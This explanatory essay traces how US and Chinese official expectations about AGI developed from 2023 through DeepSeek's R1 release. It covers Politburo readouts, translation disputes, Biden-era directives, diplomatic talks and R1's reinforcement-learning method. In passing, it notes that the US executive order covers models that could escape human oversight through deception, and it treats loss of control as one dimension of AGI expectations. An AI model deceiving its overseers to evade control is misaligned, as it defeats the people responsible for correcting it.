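# Evidence of converging US and Chinese expectations about AGI since 2023

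## What it means for two governments' expectations of AGI to converge

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. People disagree about when it will come and whether today's methods lead to it. From about 2023, the US and Chinese governments, whose countries have the strongest AI industries, seemed to disagree about it too. US officials and advisers began to treat AGI as a near prospect that could decide the balance of power with China, while Chinese leaders spoke of AI mainly as a way to upgrade factories and public services. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, noted that this divergence was puzzling because the two governments hold similar views of what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space. Whether the gap has narrowed since 2023 depends a good deal on what counts as an expectation.

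### The parts of an expectation

Definitions of AGI vary. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines it as AI that equals or outdoes people in most mental abilities and can apply them to many kinds of task. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has set the threshold at more than 80% of human capabilities. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. One proposed way to reach superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does the research that produces a better system, which then does the next round, with less and less human help. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) describes this as the dominant working theory in the leading American laboratories.

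An expectation about AGI has four parts, and a person can change their mind about one of them without touching the rest.

- Arrival: when AGI comes, if it comes.
- Path: by what method. It might be software that automates its own research, or embodied AI, which learns by acting through a body, usually a robot's.
- Power: what AGI gives its holder, whether a lead that nobody can close or a head start that rivals soon make up.
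- Danger: how likely AGI is to escape human control.

In two imaginary states, Arden and Boria, ministers expect AGI around 2035. Arden's ministers believe that the first country to build it will gain a permanent lead in weapons and research. Boria's ministers remember how quickly their firms copied foreign solar panels, and expect them to do the same with AGI. The two governments agree about when AGI will arrive but disagree widely about how much power it will give the country that builds it first, so Arden spends its money on one enormous project while Boria trains engineers and waits. A newspaper could truthfully report that both governments now expect AGI within a decade, but the report would mislead readers about how similar their expectations are.

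Some real people share Boria's attitude. Chan quotes Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, who argued in early 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical approach once someone else has shown it works.

The slang term "AGI-pilled", common in this debate, combines several of the parts. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 dialogue between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, it means believing that AI will probably surpass humans in essentially all relevant fields within years rather than decades, and that this justifies very large investment. Someone could believe all of that without worrying about control. Wanting AGI is also separate from expecting it. In September 2025, a writer for The Wire China thought it unclear whether China's top leaders regarded AGI as a desirable goal at all.

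Convergence can also happen in more than one direction. Chinese leaders might adopt the American view, roughly that AGI is close, that self-improving software will produce it, and that whoever builds it first will keep the advantage. American officials might instead come to see AI as Chinese planners do, as a general-purpose technology like electricity that most benefits whoever uses it most widely. Or both might come to fear losing control of AI systems while agreeing about little else. An American speech about spreading AI through the economy and a Chinese warning about software escaping human control would narrow different gaps, so it would be a mistake to add them together as evidence of convergence.

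Expectations about AGI affect whether states will make restraint agreements, which are deals to limit or slow their own work on frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day). Ministers who think AGI is remote have little reason to give anything up to avert it, and may suspect that a rival who proposes a limit only wants to freeze its own lead. Ministers who think the first holder of AGI will dominate have a reason to refuse even if they are frightened. Convergence could therefore make agreements more or less likely, depending on which expectations change. Qian quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who said in December 2025 that he was thankful China did not strike him as AGI-pilled and that he thought dangerous outcomes were very possible if that changed.

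### Whose expectations

Expectations about AGI belong to particular people in a country, not to the country as a whole. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking how AGI-pilled China is to first specify what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Her own material suggests that people can use the term without much interest in the concept. A Chinese online handbook called "Way to AGI" had drawn more than two million visitors, but among its hundreds of documents she found two articles about AGI as a concept. Much of the rest taught people to make money from chatbots. The term also appears in the name of a Shanghai bar, the "AGI Bar".

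For an agreement between states, the expectations of top leaders matter most. In China, that means Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Communist Party body of about two dozen senior officials around him. Ministries come next because they turn leaders' phrases into budgets, which can be much less ambitious than the phrases suggest. After the Politburo took up the Chinese term for AGI in 2023, the industry ministry made it a focus of a funding round. According to ChinaTalk, the ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects it described were to have data centres of 1,024 AI chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

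Company founders talk far more boldly. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was its destination. But Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* observes that such statements often reflect founders' personal views rather than their company's, because many firms have no shared definition of the term. It also reports that Zhu Song-Chun, a scientist who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, thinks most company people who talk about AGI are using the word to raise money.

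The United States has the same layers, but influence moves between them differently. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Johanna Costigan argues that the American conversation about AGI largely follows statements from the laboratories, whereas Chinese companies take their cues from officials. If she is right, similar talk from founders in Hangzhou and San Francisco is better evidence of Washington's future views than of Beijing's. It is relevant to Chinese policy only to the extent that China's leaders listen to founders and scientists, as they do to some.

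### Tongyong rengong zhineng

Much of the argument about what Chinese leaders believe depends on how people interpret the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, but *tongyong* is ambiguous because it can mean "general" or "in common use". Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives three English translations that people choose between according to context: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence. Chinese scholars also see the ambiguity. Yan's *论通用人工智能之"通"*, an essay on the "general" in the phrase, distinguishes between not being limited to one field and resembling human intelligence.

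In 2017 it was reasonable to read the phrase modestly, as "general-purpose" AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI development plan that year, and Chan points out that the phrase occurs in it only once, in passing, in a line about research on mathematical models and theories. ChatGPT was five years away. The AI that officials cared about was face recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation, all of it specialised, so "general-purpose" had a clear meaning by contrast. Some American analysts reject this reading. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* treats the 2017 plan as an announcement of China's intent to build AGI. To show that the intent was genuine, it cites a survey of scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 that found a significant body of work on precursor technologies. The survey is decent evidence about scientists, but one passing phrase seems thin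 support for a claim about the State Council.

The Politburo's use of the phrase in April 2023 is harder to interpret. In the official summary of a regular meeting, it called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and for guarding against risks. An article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* then explained the difference between specialised and general AI, and both Chan and the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate take this as a sign that the leaders meant something fairly mundane. Yet in the passage that Chan translates, the writer also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as people do and solves unfamiliar tasks creatively, which is close to AGI. The writer may not have cared much about the distinction.

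Zilan Qian argues that by 2026 it no longer made sense to read *tongyong rengong zhineng* as meaning only general-purpose AI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists it as something for China to explore, and the next sentence lists "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) as something to develop and deploy. If the older phrase still meant only general-purpose AI, it is hard to see why the drafters would have distinguished the two. Costigan disagrees and translates the phrase in the plan as "general-purpose" AI, meaning generality of use rather than human-like intelligence. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the same DigiChina forum, translates it as artificial general intelligence without comment.

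Qian's argument is stronger because she relies on the surrounding text, while Costigan relies mostly on the literal sense of the words. Her argument shows that the drafters had in mind something beyond today's large models, but not that they meant a machine equal to a skilled human, let alone that they expect one soon or think it dangerous.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two CSET specialists, would call this discussion of terminology a distraction. They told Kuo, who interviews experts for *The Diplomat*, that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that people use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. This evidence makes it more likely that the phrase means AGI in any given document,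 but it doesn't establish what a committee of party drafters meant in a particular sentence.

### Study sessions and the rank of a text

Xi seldom speaks at length about AI in public, so outsiders watch Politburo study sessions closely. According to the translator's notes to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), these have been held roughly every six weeks under Xi. An outside expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi states his position. Two sessions have dealt with AI, in October 2018 and April 2025.

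A session generally settles and publicizes a view that the leader already holds. According to ChinaTalk, party staff choose the lecturer and work with them until the talk fits the leader's priorities. One professor needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be three dress rehearsals. Occasionally a session precedes a larger action, as in July 2023, when a session on military affairs preceded a purge of generals. The public gets only the readout, not a recording or the lecture slides.

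Other Chinese texts carry less weight, or a different kind. There is no official scale, so this ranking is a rule of thumb. Xi's own words come first because officials below him repeat them. The industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 study session, and Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* traces how a phrase Xi used in April 2025 about the coming Five-Year Plan spread down the state hierarchy. A State Council document is weaker evidence than a leader's speech of what the leader thinks, but it is a better guide to what ministries and provinces will do. One example is the AI+ initiative of August 2025, the programme for putting AI to use across the economy and society. The weight of an article in the party journal *Qiushi* depends mostly on the office its author holds.

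Newspaper commentary needs the most careful interpretation. CSIS's *Original Source*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes *People's Daily* as the party's official mouthpiece and notes that certain pen names mark its authoritative commentaries. A signed article by a scientist in the same paper carries less authority. Gao Wen, who had lectured at the 2018 session, wrote there in February 2025 that AI was moving from weak to strong AI. The article's publication suggests that the editors found his opinion acceptable, but it is little evidence of whether Xi shares it.

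### Words and costly signals

Officials write even the highest-ranking texts for an audience. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 study session, Triolo describes such sessions as a way for Xi to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the session's readout did not mention large language models or AGI. She concluded that the leaders did not want to make these subjects central for an outside audience, and that the subjects may not have been central to their own thinking either. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* goes further in interpreting an omission, and treats Xi's 2018 speech as presupposing AGI ambitions even though he did not use the term.

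Public statements can understate or overstate what a government expects of AGI. Chinese officials might play AGI down to avoid alarming Americans, although Chan argues that a government trying to hide its aims would probably stop its country's founders from discussing AGI in interviews. Founders have a financial reason to promote AGI because they have shares to sell. State-backed scientists, as Qian shows, present AGI research as a contribution to the AI+ initiative, since the state has said it wants such contributions. Heads of American AI laboratories benefit from predicting that AGI is near, and officials in Washington who want chip controls or lighter regulation also have reason to talk of a race.

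Costly signals are therefore of interest. These are acts that are expensive to fake, such as spending money or giving up sales. Chan proposes three, arguing that Chinese leaders sprinting for AGI would have rushed to import as many of the American company Nvidia's H200 chips as they could get, put the country's scattered computing power under central control, and told laboratories to stop publishing their best models for anyone to download. As of February 2026, he saw none of these.

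Spending can be ambiguous evidence of whether a government expects AGI. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate objects that China has no giant clusters because American export controls keep the chips out, so low spending reflects a shortage of chips rather than a lack of belief. The sceptic answers that China added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024 and spread them over small, often underused sites. That reply is fair for the period, and it suggests that nobody with the power to concentrate the chips thought it urgent to do so. Large sums can be ambiguous too. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years, but the money also covered robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, which a government would want whether or not it expected AGI.

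Another problem with Chan's tests is that they suit the American path to AGI. Someone who expects AGI to come from automated software research should hoard chips and keep models secret, while someone who expects it to come from machines learning in the physical world should fund robots and places to train them. Chinese local governments have funded camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, but this may not reflect an expectation of AGI, since a country with a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce has reason to buy robots anyway.

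## 2023 and 2024: how far apart the two countries began

The official documents of 2023 and 2024 show a smaller gap between US and Chinese views of AGI than the belief that Beijing saw AI mainly as an economic engine would suggest. Qian recounts that this belief used to comfort people who worried about US–Chinese competition. China's top leaders publicly mentioned AGI, or something close to it, while President Biden's two main AI directives did not. The two countries differed much more in what officials and their advisers believed in private, and in how much money companies were willing to risk.

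### The Politburo's sentence

The Politburo met on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, for one of its regular reviews of the economy. The readout contained only one sentence on AI, at the end of a paragraph on modernising industry, just after electric cars, charging stations and power grids. It then moved on to consumer demand, housing and local government debt. This placement makes *tongyong rengong zhineng* look like one more industry to encourage.

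Chinese state media translated the phrase into English in two ways. *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), from the news agency Xinhua, has "artificial general intelligence" and calls for "remaining on high alert against risks". *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), from the state broadcaster CGTN, has "general artificial intelligence" and calls more mildly for paying attention to risk prevention. The Chinese sentence, which Heide quotes in full, uses the same verb, "attach importance to", for both the technology and its risks. Xinhua's English therefore makes the Politburo sound more worried than the original supports.

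Other readers also took the sentence to be about AGI. In Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, Jiang and Feng described AGI as a more powerful version of current AI and wrote that China's leaders had gone public with their concerns about it. On the day of the meeting, Zheshang Securities, a Chinese brokerage, told investors that the term meant machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. It then recommended watching seven markets, including smart cars, home appliances and care for the elderly. The brokerage's analysts evidently saw no conflict between a demanding definition of AGI and a modest idea of what it would do, and the Politburo may not have seen one either. The state-run *Economic Daily* defined the term, in Heide's translation, as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability," which sets no threshold of human ability.

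The sentence was new mainly because of who issued it. Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, thought it was the first use of the term "AGI" in a statement attributed to Xi. They also found earlier uses at lower levels of government, in a 2019 article in the prosecutors' newspaper about the criminal liability of "AGI robots" and in the name of an "AGI Innovation Park" that Beijing's city government began funding in 2021. Jamestown Foundation dates the first local AGI initiatives to 2020. Chinese officials therefore knew of the idea before ChatGPT, though they used the term loosely.

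In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the Politburo must at least have discussed human-level AI. That seems plausible, but such a discussion would show only that the leaders knew of the idea, not what they thought of it.

### What the city of Beijing did with it

Local governments had to turn the sentence into policy, and Beijing's city government took the lead. On 30 May 2023 it issued measures to promote innovation in general AI, and around the same time published a plan for partnerships with industry. According to Heide, the city described the need for computing power as "urgent" in these documents. It planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to borrow more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It also set up a data partnership with nine founding members and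 proposed a platform where the public could label training data.

The measures also had a safety section. The city wanted independent non-profit organisations to develop tests for large models, and it required security assessments for models that could influence public opinion on a large scale. It also supported research on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to pursue what its users want. City officials were evidently concerned about both political control and control of the models themselves.

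Heide considers the documents a clear shift towards the methods of the leading Western laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. CSET emphasises a clause on "exploring new paths" to general AI, including robots that learn in open environments and software modelled on the brain. Both descriptions are accurate, but the clause is the last of five items in its section, and the first four are about large language models. The city put most of its effort into the American method and kept some alternatives going.

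Anhui and Guangdong provinces also announced AGI initiatives. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that the details were mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. This is a fair objection to treating the initiatives' titles as evidence that officials expected superhuman AI. It is a weaker objection to the claim that officials wanted AGI, since a government could want AGI in order to improve hospitals.

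### Chinese doubts about language models

Many of the scientists who advised the Chinese government did not believe language models alone would lead to AGI. CSET collected their statements in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. The harshest is from Zhu Song-Chun, who founded his Beijing institute on the premise that language models are a dead end. He said that adding parameters to existing models could not produce general AI, and compared China's achievements with these models to climbing Everest when the goal was the Moon. Zeng Yi, who leads a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought researchers would have to copy the structure of the brain and the mechanisms of evolution.

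Zhu and Zeng were criticising a rival method while seeking support for their own. Tang Jie's doubts are more telling, because he had designed several large language models and founded Zhipu, a company that develops them. He thought making models larger would keep working for a long time, but that AI would need to be "embodied in the world" to reach human level. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also expected larger models to keep improving. He wanted to combine them with robots and brain emulation because he thought a model trained on a fixed dataset lacks what comes from sensing the world in real time.

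CSET also looked for these doubts in scientific papers. It searched for papers since 2021 by mainly Chinese authors on both general AI and language models, found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, and selected 24 that dealt with obstacles between language models and AGI. These papers are weaker evidence than the statements, because several describe more efficient ways to adapt a language model to a new task, or ways to get more out of its prompts, which a researcher who believed strongly in language models would also want. CSET didn't run a matching search of American papers, so the study can't show that Chinese researchers were more doubtful than American ones.

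CSET acknowledges that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of Western scientists. The two countries differed more in who controlled the money. In the United States, the largest investments came from companies committed to language models, while in China the critics ran state-backed institutes and officials listened to them. Wu Zhaohui, a former vice minister of science, said in March 2024 that China must explore multiple routes to general AI. The following month Haidian, the Beijing district where more than 90 companies were developing large models, published a three-year plan for embodied AI.

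Chinese founders and investors were divided as well. ChinaTalk quotes Yang Zhilin, chief executive of the start-up Moonshot AI, as calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. In early 2024 the venture capitalist Allen Zhu called believers in AGI delusional. By ChinaTalk's figures, Alibaba had invested about $1 billion in Moonshot, compared with Microsoft's $14 billion in OpenAI.

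### Washington under Biden

American officials were talking about AGI in private well before they put it in a presidential directive. Biden's executive order of October 2023 used emergency production powers to make companies report very large training runs (more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations) and share the results of safety tests. Much of the rest had nothing to do with frontier AI. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which criticises the attention paid to hypothetical future systems, notes that the order also mentions civil rights, competition, labour and discrimination. The order does not mention AGI, but its definition of the models it covers includes those that could escape human oversight through deception, so its drafters had thought about loss of control.

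The national security memorandum of October 2024 was closer to a strategy for frontier AI. Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable models faster, help protect American laboratories from foreign spies, and support government testing of new models. The memorandum treats leadership in AI as a matter of national power. It too leaves out AGI, and covers general-purpose models near the current limit of performance rather than a future machine equal to humans.

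Officials went further in private. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that senior members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. The ideas spread among them that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas helped to justify the controls on selling advanced chips to China. Transformer quotes reporters from the news site Axios, who said that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff came back to China. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was more guarded after he left office. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he wasn't sure AI able to do almost any human cognitive task would arrive within about four years, but that he expected something like it.

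The bluntest proposal came from outside the administration, in the November 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China. The commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. It wanted multi-year contracts for AI and data centre companies, and priority for their suppliers under defence procurement rules. On the day the report was published, a journalist who covers AI and geopolitics called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare" in The Obsolete Newsletter.

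The recommendation is good evidence that the idea of an AGI race had become respectable in Congress's advisory bodies. But it reveals little about US policy, because the commission can only advise and Congress did not fund the programme before Biden left office.

| Date | Text | Does it name AGI? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Politburo readout | Yes, in one sentence, if the phrase means AGI | The economy |
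| May 2023 | Beijing city's measures | Yes, in the title, with the same ambiguity | Computing power, data and research for large models |
| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | No | International rules and access to AI |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | No | Safety reporting, civil rights, federal use of AI |
| October 2024 | Biden's national security memorandum | No | Frontier AI in defence and intelligence |
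| November 2024 | The commission's report | Yes, in its first recommendation | Advice to Congress on China |

China's highest authorities used the term "AGI" more often than their US counterparts, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that Beijing was more interested in AGI. Similar word counts are often used to argue that Washington was more interested.

### A survey that pointed the other way

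Surveys of researchers rarely separate the two countries. The best-known one that did is from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and got 352 replies. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast for a 50% chance was 28 years among respondents from China and 76 years among those from the United States, or roughly 2044 and 2092. Asian respondents as a whole expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

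The result dates from before the first large language models. The researchers also sorted people by where they had taken their first degree, and many of those from Asia had since moved abroad. This is an important limitation, because the result describes the expectations of Chinese-educated scientists, not all of whom were in China. Still, it is evidence against the idea that Chinese scientists have a long-standing cultural resistance to AGI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, the forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks. That figure combines all countries, so it can't show whether the earlier difference had lasted.

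### Official contacts

The two governments had three notable exchanges about AI in this period, all of which dealt more with its dangers than with its progress. In November 2023, the United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed a declaration with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through either deliberate misuse or a failure to control it as intended. Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science, led China's delegation. A few months earlier, he had told a conference in Beijing that ChatGPT would bring a new industrial revolution, according to a CSIS collection of translations.

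Two weeks before Bletchley, Xi had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road programme. The initiative calls for AI to always remain under human control and for governments to test systems according to their level of risk. It also opposes forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, an obvious complaint about American chip controls. Chinese diplomats could cite the same text to support a safety agreement or to reject one they thought would preserve an American lead.

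That tension showed when officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, whom Transformer names among the people behind the chip controls, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to US restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

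Biden and Xi were more definite in Lima that November, when both affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American framework published with the October memorandum already barred agencies from removing people from such decisions, so Biden gave up nothing. Xi's agreement was more informative because China had not said this before. But someone who thought AGI was a fantasy could also have agreed to it, because automated launch systems are dangerous even when the software is unsophisticated, and perhaps especially then.

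### Was the race an American story?

By the end of 2024 many Americans assumed that the two countries were racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that only American companies were racing. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers thought AGI was not imminent and saw the current technology as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. Their 2024 reform resolution was about economic development and technological bottlenecks, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large AGI project.

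The second half of the argument is about who benefited from the race narrative. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the strongest version, which is that the narrative "began as" a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that many of its promoters gained investment or lighter regulation by telling it. Transformer's history has examples from before AGI entered the discussion. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI warned of China while seeking and winning Pentagon contracts. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI, and shortly afterwards he started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data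 centres.

Companies were not the only source of the "AI Cold War" narrative, and their interest in it doesn't make it false. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and found that the framing came largely from officials and policy commentators who treated AI as a security matter. Transformer's account supports this, describing foundations and former academics, some with long-standing worries about catastrophic risk, who moved into government and brought the idea of a decisive lead with them. They seem to have believed what they said. Transformer discloses that its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the work it describes.

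CSET researchers William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang reject the premise that China lacked interest in AGI. In the interview with Kuo, they said of the US and China, "Both sides are talking the same endgame." They had been making this case since before ChatGPT. *China's Advanced AI Research*, which they published with colleagues in 2022, used public sources to identify who in China was taking steps towards general AI and proposed a permanent system for monitoring them. On this view, the critiques they later collected came from people who wanted AGI enough to argue about how to build it.

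Zhu's translator at CSET reads the sources differently, and in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* chose "general purpose AI" over "AGI" as the better rendering of what Chinese writers usually mean. Zhu, a leading Chinese advocate of general AI, shares part of the critics' complaint about the race story. He argues that the competition is above all a struggle to control the narrative, and that the United States attracts the world's capital and uses it to widen its technological lead.

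Distinguishing between pursuing AGI and racing to build it resolves much of the disagreement. A country can fund fusion research for decades without racing anyone to build a reactor. Hannas and Chang have good evidence that Chinese scientists had worked towards general AI for years with public money. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke have good grounds for saying that the leadership showed no urgency about it. In early 2025, ChinaTalk also found no clear sign that senior Chinese policymakers expected AGI soon. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubted that even the American talk amounted to a race yet.

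The word "fiction" is too strong for the American side, where officials acted on the belief. It is also too strong for China if it implies that nobody there was trying to build AGI. But it fairly describes the claim that Beijing was racing to build AGI, which the commission did not establish even though its recommendation depended on it.

### The gap at the end of 2024

The two countries differed most clearly on when AGI would arrive. Influential people around Biden thought it might be only a few years away and made policy with that in mind. China's leaders gave no date, and most of the scientists they listened to thought AGI still required important advances. Outsiders don't know what Xi himself expected, so this comparison relies on the views of advisers in both countries.

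The two countries' views overlapped more on how AGI would be reached. American companies and officials mostly expected it to come from larger language models and more chips. Chinese officials also funded large models, but treated them as one of several routes, along with robots and brain-inspired systems.

Beliefs about power are the hardest to compare. Some people in the White House believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Chinese leaders thought AI mattered to national strength, but the 2023 and 2024 texts give almost no indication of whether they thought a small lead in AGI could become permanent. China's scattered AI chips are ambiguous evidence on this point too.

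The two governments' views were closest on AI's dangers, at least in what they would sign, but China had a broader idea of danger. On the same day that Beijing city issued its measures, Xi chaired a party meeting that warned of AI's risks and called for stronger national security, as Macau Daily Times reported in *CPC warns of AI risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the party considered a chatbot that undermined political stability a security problem. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for the public. The delay shows that officials would slow a product down to keep control of it, though they mainly wanted to control what it told people.

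## 2025: DeepSeek, reasoning models and the change in what looked possible

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. R1 was a reasoning model, a language model trained through reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error) to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model only four months earlier. Americans who had assumed that Chinese companies were well behind had to reconsider, and so did many Chinese. It is less clear that R1 changed anyone's expectations about AGI.

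### How a reasoning model learns

Developers begin with a base model, an ordinary language model that has learned to continue text by processing trillions of words. It has seen a great deal of worked mathematics and computer code, so it can already solve some hard problems some of the time. Reinforcement learning makes it solve them more often. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes the procedure:

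1. The developers collect problems whose answers a computer can check. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the correct one. For programming, it runs the code against a set of tests.
2. The model writes 16 separate solutions to each problem, including its working.
3. A simple program rewards each solution for a correct answer and for keeping the working in a marked-off space. Nobody grades the working itself.
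4. The training software compares the 16 rewards by subtracting their average from each one and dividing by their standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the model so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely, with a limit on how far the model can change at once.
6. The cycle starts again with new problems. DeepSeek ran it 10,400 times for its first version.

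If 4 of the 16 solutions to a problem are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. Each right solution then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 were wrong, they would all score the same and the model would learn nothing from that problem. This is why the method works much better on a base model that is already good, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed out.

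The first version, R1-Zero, began writing longer solutions during training without being instructed to, because longer working more often led to a right answer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek helped by doubling the maximum solution length late in training, after which both length and scores jumped.

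In everyday use, too, a reasoning model may write thousands of words of working before it answers a hard question, so whoever runs it can get better answers by using more computing power on each question. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt each AIME problem 16 times and took the most common answer, the score rose again, to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's solutions were unpleasant to read and switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other work such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on both sets. A last round of reinforcement learning made R1 more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers.

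This mattered to a country short of chips because better models had usually come from training bigger ones on more data, which takes a very large cluster. DeepSeek turned its base model into R1 with about 5% of the chip hours it had used to train V3, the finished version of that base model. It also used R1's solutions to teach much smaller models to reason. But a country can't escape a chip shortage this way, because long answers use more computing power every time someone asks a question. DeepSeek's researchers listed sufficient computing power as one of three things the method needs, along with hard problems and a reliable way to check answers.

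### R1's scores and what it cost

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access in mainland China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
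| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Epoch AI found 11 tests with scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch expected o1 to be slightly better overall, since companies tend to publish the comparisons that suit them. Newer models passed both systems long ago, and the scores now matter only for what people concluded from them at the time.

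Much of the astonishment was about how little DeepSeek's models cost to train. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report excludes earlier research and experiments from this figure. DeepSeek gave no figure for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a cost of $294,000. CTV News reported that this was far below the figures for American rivals, but a fair comparison has to include the cost of the base model, V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for V3.

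Two independent calculations suggest that DeepSeek did not understate the larger figure, although some people suspected that even this was too low. Epoch AI estimated the computation used in training from the size of the model and its training data, and thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of that design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used known relationships between model size, data and computing power to predict 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Both calculations cover only the final training run, so they can't show how much DeepSeek spent on failed runs.

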